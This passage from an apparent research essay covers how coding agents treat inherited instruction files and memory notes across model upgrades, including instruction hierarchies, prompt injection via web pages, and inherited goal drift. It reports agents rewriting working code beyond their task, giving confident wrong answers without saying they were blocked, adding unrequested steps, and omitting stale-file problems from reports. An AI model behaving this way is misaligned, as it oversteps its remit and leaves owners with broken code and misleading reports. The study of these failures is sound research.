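There is a good deal of evidence that they do. Besides the cuts by Anthropic and OpenAI, Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes a user who had Fable review 166 instruction files. Fable flagged instructions to double-check work and restate the plan, and the user found that deleting them improved the results. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished the game Pokémon FireRed using only screen images, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools.

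All of this concerns how to do the work. During training, a better model can learn to check its results or plan ahead, so it no longer needs a file telling it to. Training can't teach it that the tool library's tests need a fake barcode scanner, though B could find that out from the failed tests. The owner's preferences are harder to discover. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that "Claude can infer intent, but it can't read your mind."

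Anthropic makes the same division in its advice on CLAUDE.md. It recommends leaving out whatever the model can see from the project's files and writing mostly about the project's pitfalls and peculiarities.

More capable models may even need more of this kind of information. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that the model has to guess what the user wants when it hasn't been told, and that larger jobs involve more of these guesses. A model that corrects one function at a time may never need the reason the owner turned down the rewrite of the fee code, but a model that can rewrite the whole program in an afternoon does. Better models can also make more use of the information they are given. In the card game Slay the Spire, a file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

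New models also behave in new ways, some of which call for extra instructions. Opus 5 tends to add steps that nobody requested, so Anthropic suggests telling it to keep to the task. Fable 5.1 gives fewer progress reports than earlier models, so users who want them have to ask.

Entry 7 shows why an instruction can matter even when the code seems to make it redundant. B can see from the fee code that it rounds down to the nearest ten pence. Without the entry, B can't tell whether the library chose this to be kind to borrowers or a programmer made a mistake, and a conscientious model might correct the rounding.

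## Authority: command, evidence or example

The tool library's reminder test fails on the last day of October. Model B finds A's note that this test fails at the end of every month for a harmless reason, so it ignores the failure. This time, though, the test failed because somebody had broken the reminders, and B would have found that out by reading the error message. B understood the note but gave it too much weight. It could also give a note too little weight, for example by starting a rewrite of the fee code after reading that the owner had turned one down.

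Inherited text can serve as a command, as evidence or as an example. It is a command if the reader does what it says because of where it came from. It is evidence if the reader treats it as a claim that may be wrong and checks it against something else, such as the code or an error message. It is an example if the reader follows the pattern it shows, although the text contains no instruction to do so.

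Wording alone doesn't determine whether an entry is a command, evidence or an example. Entry 8, "Send reminders through version 2 of the mail service", reads like a command, but the owner wrote it because version 2 worked, and B can check whether it still does. A record of how A handled a job contains no commands, but B may copy A's approach.

### How models rank their sources

Developers train models to give some sources in their context priority over others. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order used at OpenAI: messages from the model's provider come first, then those from the application's developer, then the user's, and last the output of tools, which includes any web page or file the agent opens. They define the rule as a filter. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be all possible responses and *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>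 the responses that the *i*-th source would accept. Going down the ranking,

*P*<sub>*i*</sub> = *P*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> if any response satisfies both, and *P*<sub>*i*</sub> = *P*<sub>*i*−1</sub> otherwise

A lower-ranked source of instructions can narrow the model's choice of responses but can't overrule a higher-ranked one. If the provider tells the model never to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's request. The main purpose of the ranking is security. A web page may contain hidden instructions to send somebody the user's files, and a model that ranks tool output last should disregard them.

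Models don't reliably follow the ranking of instructions without training. In Guo and colleagues' method, one model writes messages meant to make a second model break a higher-ranking instruction, and a program checks whether the second model followed that instruction. After this training, GPT-5 Mini followed the ranking 94.1% of the time across 16 tests, up from 84.1%.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives no authority to instructions in tool output or the model's own earlier messages unless a higher-ranking source grants it. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". The revision also has a new part on context. It explains how memories and past conversations should inform the model's understanding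 of what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), which makes memory a form of evidence about the user's wishes.

The rank of a piece of persistent state depends on how the harness delivers it. Codex, like Claude Code, puts the instruction file into a user message, as Xu and Wu (2026) describe in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. But Codex puts its summary of the memory notes among the developer's instructions, so on a strict reading of the ranking, notes a model wrote outrank the file the owner wrote. A note or skill that the agent opens itself arrives as tool output, though the harness may have told the agent to follow it. An update to the harness can therefore change a sentence's rank even if the file stays the same.

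### Conventions that the code contradicts

Xu and Wu tested what agents do when the instruction file is out of date. They built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently used one convention and the file specified another. In one, the file specified `print` for reporting messages, while the code used a logging library. Each project came with a request for a new feature. The request didn't mention conventions, but building the feature required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. There were 16 kinds of choice, and each also appeared with the two conventions swapped, so that a model's own preferences wouldn't decide the result.

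Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each did every project twice unchanged and twice with one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code wherever code and documentation disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. There were 320 runs in total.

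Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the stale file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code.

| Agent | Extra sentence | Choices that followed the code | Runs that reported a conflict | Runs that rewrote existing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | no | 7.5% | 79 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Claude Code | yes | 94.4% | 80 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Codex | no | 0.8% | 2 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
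| Codex | yes | 88.3% | 80 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Claude Code reported a conflict in 79 of its 80 runs without the sentence, but still followed the file in 86.2% of the choices in those runs. In one reply it listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it rewrote working code to match the file. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

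Xu and Wu's explanation is that the model ranks the file above the code. The file reaches the model as an instruction, whereas the code reaches it as output from a file-reading tool, which models are trained to rank lower. Claude Code also introduces the file with a statement that the model must follow the instructions exactly as written. Codex followed the file even more often without such a statement, so the statement isn't necessary.

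The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A sentence saying which source wins would probably change the result no matter why agents followed the file. A more direct test would be to deliver the same stale line as tool output and check whether agents still obey it. The ranking also can't fully explain the result, because Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of the choices about how to store money and how to handle configuration.

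Xu and Wu's single sentence had a surprisingly large effect. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that stating the ranking of sources in the prompt helped little on IHEval, a benchmark of conflicts between sources. Xu and Wu's sentence is more specific because it names the two sources that disagree and states which to follow, so the model doesn't have to work out how a general ranking applies.

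In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found that agents followed a written standard over conflicting code in all 39 trials. At first the standard described the better practice, such as storing money as whole cents, and the code showed the worse one. When the researchers swapped the two, the agents still followed the standard and wrote the worse code.

When the code already used the better practice, agents chose that practice in 100% of decisions if the standard agreed with the code, 33% if there was no standard, and 0% if the standard prescribed the worse practice. Deleting a wrong standard is therefore better than keeping it, but correcting it is better still. The 33% also suggests that the example set by existing code has a fairly weak influence on these agents when no text tells them to follow it.

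An owner who relies on the agent to report missing information may lose that help when the model changes. Mohammadi and colleagues removed every fact that a task needed and recorded whether the agent said it was blocked. Claude Opus said so in all eight trials and Haiku in one of eight. GPT-5 in Codex never did, and gave a confident wrong answer each time.

### Paths that no longer exist

Conventions are partly a matter of taste, so neither the file nor the code can be proved wrong. Other stale lines are false. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three such lines from real projects: a command for running tests, the location of a file, and a procedure for adding a component. All three had been correct until somebody moved the code.

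The researchers planted bugs in these projects and had Claude Code fix them with the line left stale, corrected or removed. There were 22 tasks and two models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, for 732 runs in all. These are the runs in which the agent used the old path:

| Line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
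| File location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents used a stale line when the task called for it. Every fix ended with running the tests, so nearly every run included the stale test command. No task required the file whose listed location was wrong, and no agent looked for it there. But agents sometimes followed a stale line even when they had better information. In 12 of 20 runs on the procedure, Sonnet searched the old folder even though the bug report named the correct module.

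Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three conditions, so measuring only whether they fixed it would have missed the harm to how they checked their work. The documented command pointed to a test folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The agents had piped its output through `tail`, which shows only the last lines, and the shell reported that `tail` had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the fix ran no tests.

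Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls on these tasks with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Removing the command saved no calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. The difference comes from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers detected no such difference for Haiku or for the other two lines.

The agents first treated the line as a command, then turned to other evidence when it failed. They found the right path in 130 of the 133 runs that had used the old one. But they mentioned the stale line in only 21 of those runs' final reports and never suggested correcting it. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Leaving the file alone may have been appropriate, since the task was to fix a bug, but the next session and the next model will start with the same false line.

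### Taking over another model's record

Text can influence a model without giving it any instruction. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulated hedge fund in which the system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit and ignore emissions. Over 30 steps the agent buys and sells shares while stakeholders send messages pressing it to consider the environment. Drift is the extent to which the agent's investments depart from its goal:

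drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*G* − *W*) / *T*

*G* is the money in shares that suit the goal, *W* the money in shares that don't, and *T* the total budget. If all the money is invested, this simplifies to *W*/*T*, so an agent with 60% of its money in the wrong shares has a drift of 0.6.

GPT-4o mini drifted from the goal under pressure. The newer models showed practically no drift when they ran the simulation from the start. The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten more steps, with the same system prompt and the full record of the run in its context.

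Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash now drifted too, and generally made choices that increased the drift. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

In a harder version, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini ran the first phase and ten steps of the second before handing over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the drift to zero within the next ten steps. Many of the other models put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. In a similar run without a handover, Qwen wrote that it had "no explicit sell orders". Making the right new decisions but leaving old ones in place is different from copying the predecessor's choices.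 Menon and colleagues count both as drift, because the system prompt told the agent to use its whole budget for the current goal.

A model that ranks instructions correctly can still adopt another model's drift. When the system prompt gave one goal and a user message gave the opposite goal, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini always followed the system prompt. Qwen followed it the next most often, yet readily adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user message but resisted drift better than Qwen in several other tests. A model uses the ranking to choose between two instructions, and a record of past purchases doesn't contain a second instruction.

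Agents drifted less in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told them to put insured patients first whatever their condition. Only Qwen still drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. The researchers suspect this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio and leaves less room for confusion.

These findings concern a full record of actions, which the new model continues as part of the same conversation. A page of memory notes is much shorter and usually reports what happened without showing every step, so it may influence the model much less. The closest equivalent in the tool library would be a transcript of A publishing the catalogue, or a skill with a long worked example. Menon and colleagues ran their tests between December 2025 and February 2026, on models that several newer generations have since replaced, so current models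 may well behave differently.

### Whether it matters who wrote the text

Model B might rely on A's notes more if it mistook them for its own, or less if it identified them as an older model's. Menon and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that advanced models can recognise their own output and tend to favour it. They therefore expected that a model might have particular difficulty departing from its own record, and designed a goal-reversal test to check this.

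In this test, the same model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing it, and let the model continue for ten steps. They counted it as having switched if its average drift from the old goal was above 0.8 in those ten steps. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons first usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Qwen and the standard version of Sonnet consistently kept pursuing profit.

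This shows that a model's own record can lead it to keep pursuing an abandoned goal. The researchers didn't repeat the reversal with a record written by another model, so it's unclear whether authorship caused the effect.

Models also can't always tell what they wrote. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish items they had produced from items that came from outside. They were nearly always right in single trials, but after a delay they did better on the outside items than on their own. The task is harder for an upgraded model, which has no earlier session of its own to compare the notes with. Claude Code's notes don't name the model that wrote them, so B would have to guess the author from the style.

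Researchers could easily test this directly by giving the same reader the same notes, labeled as written by the reader itself, an earlier version of it, another company's model, or the owner. Some notes would be correct and some would contain a planted error. The researchers would have to count both how often the reader followed an error and how often it disregarded a correct note, since a label that makes the reader suspicious could lead it to follow fewer errors but disregard more correct notes.

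### Deferring and overriding

If a new model always defers to inherited text, it preserves the text's errors, but if it overrides the text whenever it seems wrong, it discards choices the owner made for good reasons. OpenAI's revised Model Spec describes much the same problem for instructions in general. As quoted by Mowshowitz, it warns against a model that "follows instructions only literally" and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

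Xu and Wu's sentence instructs the agent to follow the code when it disagrees with the file. That was right in their experiment, where the file was always outdated, but in a real project the file may be ahead of the code. For example, a team might decide to store money as whole cents and write down the new rule before anybody has converted the old modules. Mohammadi and colleagues' first trials were similar, and the agents wrote better code by following the standard. With Xu and Wu's sentence in place, they would presumably have copied the old mistake, though they would at least have reported the disagreement. The instruction to report disagreements is useful whichever source is right.

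When B can't check an entry, the best choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the entry is still valid, *V* the cost of overriding a valid entry, and *E* the cost of obeying an outdated one. Obeying is better on average if

*p* > *E* / (*E* + *V*)

Entry 6 bans writing to the live database. Here *V* could be the loss of every loan record, while *E* is a little inconvenience. If *V* is a thousand times *E*, B should obey the ban even if the chance that it still applies is only 1%. For entry 8, B hardly needs the formula, because it can send a test message through version 2 of the mail service and see whether it arrives.

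Xu and Wu suggest that developers train models to tell rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, so a model can't disprove it by reading the code. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so a model can check it. An owner could already mark the difference in the file, for example by adding "owner's decision" to a rule and "check this first" to a description. These labels would add only a few words, but none of these studies tested them.

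Entry 7 is harder to classify. Suppose B finds that the fee code now rounds to the nearest ten pence, contrary to the entry's instruction to round down. If the owner has changed the policy, the entry is stale and B should leave the code alone. If a volunteer changed the rounding by accident, the code is wrong and borrowers are paying too much. B can look up the change in the project's history, where a message such as "new fee policy from April" would show that the policy had changed. If the message is only "tidy up", B has to ask the owner. The owner should then tell B to put the answer into the file, since the agents in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment never corrected a file unprompted.

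## Rewriting: what survives when each model revises the notes

The owner of the tool library confirms that late fees still round down to the nearest ten pence, and asks B to record the answer. B can add a few words to entry 7 and leave the other nine entries alone. Or it can tidy the whole file and write out a new version, in which case all ten entries depend on what B writes.

Switching models doesn't cause this by itself. When a colleague copies the project, the computer reproduces the instruction file character by character, and the hundredth copy is the same as the first. In a reconstruction, a model reads the old text and composes a replacement:

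*F*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *r*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*F*<sub>*n*</sub>, *D*)

Here *F*<sub>*n*</sub> is the file after *n* rewrites, *r*<sub>*θ*</sub> is rewriting by a model with weights *θ*, and *D* is anything else the model consults, such as old transcripts or the code. The weights now affect both what the file contains and how a model reads it.

### Products that rewrite memory automatically

When an agent adds notes one at a time, duplicates and contradictions build up. Several vendors have therefore added a clean-up step, often called dreaming or consolidation. Letta counts this step among the features now central to harnesses such as Claude Code and its own Letta Code.

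In *Anthropic tests ‘auto dream’ to clean up Claude Code's memory*, Sawers (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was testing a feature that periodically reviews and rewrites Claude Code's stored notes. According to the blogger finisky, in *How Claude Dreams*, a background agent reads past session transcripts, merges and corrects the notes, and writes the result back to disk. These notes aren't part of the project's repository, so its Git history has no earlier version of them. CLAUDE.md is normally in the repository. Anthropic says the command that drafts it suggests improvements to an existing file instead of overwriting it.

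Anthropic's hosted service for running agents keeps more, because it leaves the old memory store unchanged when a model rewrites the notes. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that a dream reads a memory store and up to 100 transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, and writes the result to a new store. The owner can then compare the two stores and discard the new one. The user picks the model that does the rewriting, which can differ from the one that wrote the notes. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, by dsebastien, lists the feature as still a research preview in October 2026.

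The same service saves a version of a note each time the note changes. It keeps these versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. To undo a change, the owner fetches the old version and writes it back. If an owner discovers in June that a rewrite in March dropped something, the version they need may be gone unless they exported it.

### How quickly entries disappear

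Suppose each entry has a 95% chance of surviving a rewrite, independently of the others. After *n* rewrites, the share left is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, so about 60% remain after ten and fewer than half after 14, which is two weeks if the clean-up runs every night. An owner with 20 notes would typically lose only one in a rewrite and could easily miss it.

Some entries are more likely to survive than others. If half of them survive each rewrite with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.91, the average is still 0.95 at the start, but 65% of entries remain after ten rewrites, and about 70% of those come from the half with the higher probability. Entries that the rewriting model tends to keep therefore make up a growing share of the file.

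Notes can also be lost suddenly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an agent rewrote its whole memory after every task in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. At step 60, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no memory. The researchers call this context collapse. This is a single case, but it shows that small losses in earlier rewrites don't rule out a large one later.

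### Drift towards what the rewriter favours

A rewrite can also change an entry instead of dropping it. Suppose two tool libraries keep notes on how to write dates. One writes the day first (convention X) and the other writes the year first (convention Y). At each rewrite, model A turns X into Y with probability 0.10, perhaps because year-first dates are common in software, and turns Y into X with probability 0.02. If *q*<sub>*n*</sub> is the chance that a library's notes specify X after *n* rewrites, then

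*q*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = 0.90*q*<sub>*n*</sub> + 0.02(1 − *q*<sub>*n*</sub>) = 0.02 + 0.88*q*<sub>*n*</sub>

The value stops changing when *q* = 0.02/0.12, which is one sixth. Both libraries approach this value, whichever convention they started with. The difference between them shrinks by 12% at each rewrite, so 28% of it remains after ten. With exact copying, both probabilities would be zero and the difference would last forever. This is why copying fidelity matters for descent, and *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation of a society of agents, counts it among the conditions for culture to accumulate.

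The psychologists Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a more general result about iterated learning, in which each learner learns from what the previous one produced. Let *p*(*h*) be a learner's prior, meaning how probable it considers a belief *h* before seeing any text, and let *p*(*d* | *h*) be the chance that a learner with that belief writes the text *d*. The next learner reads *d* and adopts a belief *h*′ with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it. The chance of going from *h* to *h*′ is then

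*K*(*h* → *h*′) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*(*h*′ | *d*) *p*(*d* | *h*)

Suppose that, across a large set of chains, the learners' beliefs are already distributed like the prior. The texts they write then have their overall probabilities *p*(*d*). Since Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*(*h*′ | *d*) *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*′), the next learners' beliefs are distributed like the prior too. Chains that start anywhere else approach the same distribution, so in the long run the learners' expectations determine what they believe, and the first text has no influence. Longer or clearer texts slow this down but don't change the final distribution.

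The result requires all the learners to have the same prior and the same idea of how beliefs lead to texts. They must learn only from the previous learner's text, and it must be possible to get from any belief to any other. They must also choose beliefs at random in proportion to their probability, because learners who always pick the most probable belief can exaggerate the prior. A model that rewrites notes may break most of these conditions, since it can copy sentences unchanged and look things up in the code, and its successor may have different expectations.

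In the anthropologist Dan Sperber's theory of cultural attraction, people who retell a story don't change it at random. If their changes lean the same way, many different versions move towards a few stable forms, called attractors. The theory doesn't require anyone to follow Bayes' rule.

### Telephone games with language models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested for attractors by passing texts along chains of language models. They gave 20 texts by humans to six models and had each chain rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, 50 times in a row. They measured each version's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or abusive it was). For each property they fitted a straight line:

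value at the end = *I* + *s* × value at the start

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain leads to *I*/(1 − *s*), which is the attractor's position. The researchers use 1 − *s* as the attractor's strength. The dates follow the same formula, with *I* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.88 for a single rewrite.

The fit gave an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Toxicity soon fell almost to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. Attraction was weakest when the models only had to rephrase, the task most like tidying notes, and strongest when they were free to continue the text.

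A straight line can have only one such end point, so it may hide others. With the two Llama models, positivity split into two groups, so the starting text may still have determined which group a chain ended in. The experiment also used models from 2024 and measured style, not facts.

A chain of models can create structure that was not in the original. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), language models learned an artificial language that began as random words, and later generations learned only part of it. In one language from the experiments, every word for two objects ends in "pepi" and every word for three ends in "pitite". A project's notes could become more regular in the same way and lose real exceptions.

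A more worrying drift for notes is that statements can come to sound more certain as they are rewritten. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise the certainty than to lower it. In one example, the rewrite presented a possible explanation for a finding as the actual explanation. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. On scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first rewrite. If A had noted that the reminder test *probably* fails for a harmless reason, rewriting might soon remove the "probably", and B would have less reason to check.

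### Memory that improves and then gets worse

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured how repeatedly rewriting memory affects an agent's performance. They used ARC-AGI-type puzzles, which require a model to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory. It then wrote lessons from the same puzzles, with access to the correct solutions, and updated its memory after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved 52.6% of them.

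In another test, coding agents had full control over their memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything in it:

| Model | No memory (%) | Best result with memory (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Part of the decline may be chance, since the best of several results is often a lucky one, but drops of 22 points are hard to explain by chance alone. Only Sonnet 5 still benefited from its memory at the end.

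The researchers found that the models combined lessons from different kinds of puzzle, and that their lessons were too specific to the puzzles they had seen. In household tasks, rewriting also removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. The tool library's note that the reminder test "fails on the last day of each month for a harmless reason" could lose its condition in the same way, becoming "sometimes fails, harmless" and then "ignore failures of the reminder test".

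### When a new model takes over the rewriting

An upgrade changes the probabilities, and so it changes where the notes are heading. Suppose model B has the opposite taste in dates, turning X into Y with probability 0.02 and Y into X with probability 0.10. Under B, X settles at five sixths. If A makes ten rewrites and B then makes ten more, the chance that each library's notes specify X develops like this:

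| Library | Start | After A's ten rewrites | After B's ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began with X | 100% | 40% | 71% |
| Began with Y | 0% | 12% | 63% |
| Difference (points) | 100 | 28 | 8 |

B moves both libraries towards X, but it doesn't restore the difference that A removed. The library that began with X is more likely to use that convention again than it was under A, but only because B tends to use it.

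Models differ in how often they change the meaning of what they rewrite. In Belem and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 nano changed the certainty of 37.5% of the scientific sentences it paraphrased, and Llama 3.3 70B changed 64.0%. The best direct evidence about swapping models comes from *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026), which simulated agents over 50 to 200 sessions. The study replaced the model that maintained an agent's memory and compared the result with a run without the swap. The new model lost facts that the old one had kept. The swap hardly affected memory systems that store material and search it, presumably because the new model had less to rewrite.

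Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested the reverse of a normal upgrade by having GPT-5.4 build a memory and the much smaller GPT-5 nano continue updating it. The memory became less useful to all three models that read it. The smaller model may not be the only cause, because GPT-5.4 had also damaged its own memory of the puzzles when updating it alone.

### What slows the loss

Version history makes a loss reversible, but only if somebody notices it before the old version expires. Letta points out that developers can compare, restore and branch text memory like any other file, which they can't practically do with model weights.

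Small edits reduce the number of entries at risk. Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose a method, ACE, that stores memory as separate numbered entries, each with a count of how often it helped or did harm. A model proposes new entries and an ordinary program merges them into the list, so the model never rewrites the whole list. On AppWorld, ACE scored 56.1% on average, compared with 51.9% for the method that had suffered the collapse. ACE also analyses mistakes in a separate step, so small edits may not account for the whole difference.

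A comparison by Zhang, Lin and colleagues isolates the effect better. GPT-5.4 processed the same puzzles in the same order under different restrictions:

| What the model could do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6 |

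Forbidding rewrites helped, but hiding the earlier lessons from the model helped more, by another 20 points. Earlier mistakes evidently influence what a model writes next even when it can't change the old text. Each of the seven memory systems tested, including ACE, later fell below its best result in at least one setting.

Small edits are also easier to check. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed the meaning of one sentence about a scientific topic, for example by making it more certain or less precise, and asked four models whether the meaning had stayed the same. The models wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the same altered sentence was part of a broader rewrite. A short checklist of the claims in the original text reduced these errors by 24 to 76 points.

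Executable tests protect the entries that affect what the code does. The tool library could add a test that a fee of £1.27 becomes £1.20. If a rewrite of the notes changed "round down" to "round to the nearest", and B changed the code to match, the result would be £1.30 and the test would fail. Tests like this can't protect the entry that records why the owner turned down a rewrite of the fee code.

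Keeping the original sources protects both kinds of entry. When GPT-5.4 rewrote its memory from the full set of solved puzzles at once, instead of after each puzzle, it still solved all 19 after 50 rounds. Goyal and Ray found that models couldn't do this when asked to repair notes without the original history.

Checking notes against their sources also keeps the two libraries from converging. Suppose that after one rewrite in five, somebody checks each library's date convention against its original decision and restores it. With model A's probabilities, the library that chose X then settles at a 73% chance of having X in its notes, and the one that chose Y settles at 5%.

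### Whether rewriting also corrects errors

An exact copy of the notes preserves their mistakes and outdated facts along with the things worth keeping. A better model might remove more errors than it adds. The puzzle experiments give some support for this. All four coding agents did better with memory for a while, and letting the model delete lessons as well as add them raised accuracy from 50% to 64%.

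However, a model can't correct an error without some way of recognising it. When ACE received the correct answers as it labelled terms in financial documents, its notes raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7%. Without the answers, they lowered it to 67.3%. Rereading is a poor substitute for such feedback. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revised answers repeatedly, and nearly all of the gain came from the first revision. The same happened when the two models revised each other's answers, even though they made different mistakes on about 30% of the questions.

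Even a rewriter that is good at correcting errors can make a file worse. Suppose that, as with the dates, each rewrite corrects a wrong entry with probability 0.10 and spoils a correct one with probability 0.02. The share of wrong entries then settles at one sixth. After ten rewrites, a file that starts with half its entries wrong improves to 26% wrong, while a file that starts with 5% wrong worsens to 13%. Someone with careful notes therefore has more reason to refuse a full rewrite than someone with careless ones, and should instead ask B to correct individual entries against the code or the transcripts.

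## Retention: what is kept, deleted and copied

Changing models deletes nothing, so an entry in an instruction file stays until a person or program removes it. Suppose the tool library has changed models four times and its instruction file now has 31 entries. Entry 4 still makes the agent stop after every third file, and nobody remembers who added the line about the label printer or why.

### Stored, loaded and copied

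An entry can stay in a file without reaching the model. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or any folder above it. If the tool library keeps its entries in AGENTS.md and a volunteer adds a one-line CLAUDE.md, Claude Code stops loading the entries, though Codex still reads them.

Projects that keep both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md can give different agents different instructions. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic and found that 16.1% gave diverging guidance. In the Dawarich project, for example, the two files specify different tools for checking JavaScript formatting. Some of the divergence may be legitimate, since half of all the pairs covered different parts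 of a project.

Skills can drop out of use in a similar way. An article that O'Reilly republished describes a system that moves skills to a dormant index if they are rarely used or don't improve results. This keeps a large library searchable, but it favours skills whose descriptions match many requests. A skill for restoring the loan records from a backup might go unused for a year and then be badly needed.

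Word-for-word copying between projects seems uncommon. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examines the instruction files of about 6,000 popular, active projects. Only 3.4% shared a paragraph with the files of at least two other owners, and about half of those also contained text from a generator or other tool. Signs of a command that drafts the file were more common, appearing in 15.8% of projects.

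Some software also writes to the file automatically. In 44 projects, the web framework Next.js had inserted a warning that its functions may differ from those in the model's training data. A newer model may already know the current functions, but the warning stays until somebody removes it or the framework's developers change it.

Copied text may not last. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues captured the built-in instructions that 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to their models (*Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2026). In June 2025, 87% of the text segments in OpenCode's instructions also appeared in Claude Code's. By August 2026, at least 95% of each agent's segments appeared in none of the other four.

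### Files grow by small additions

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. The median edit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every type of file. Edits to Claude Code and Codex files typically came about a day apart. Of 100 edits the researchers read, 66 added instructions, 32 changed existing ones and 19 deleted some.

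Vendors delete much more of their own text. Between releases, the five agents in Paixão and colleagues' study gained 3,108 segments of instructions and lost 2,751, mostly in a few large revisions.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories to find out how long each instruction lasts. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's history. Rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions at once accounted for 67.2% of all deleted instructions.

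Apart from these rewrites, instructions became less likely to be deleted as they got older. If *a* is the number of times somebody has changed the file since the instruction was added, the fitted chance of deletion at the next change is

*h*(*a*) = 0.072 × e<sup>−0.222*a*</sup>

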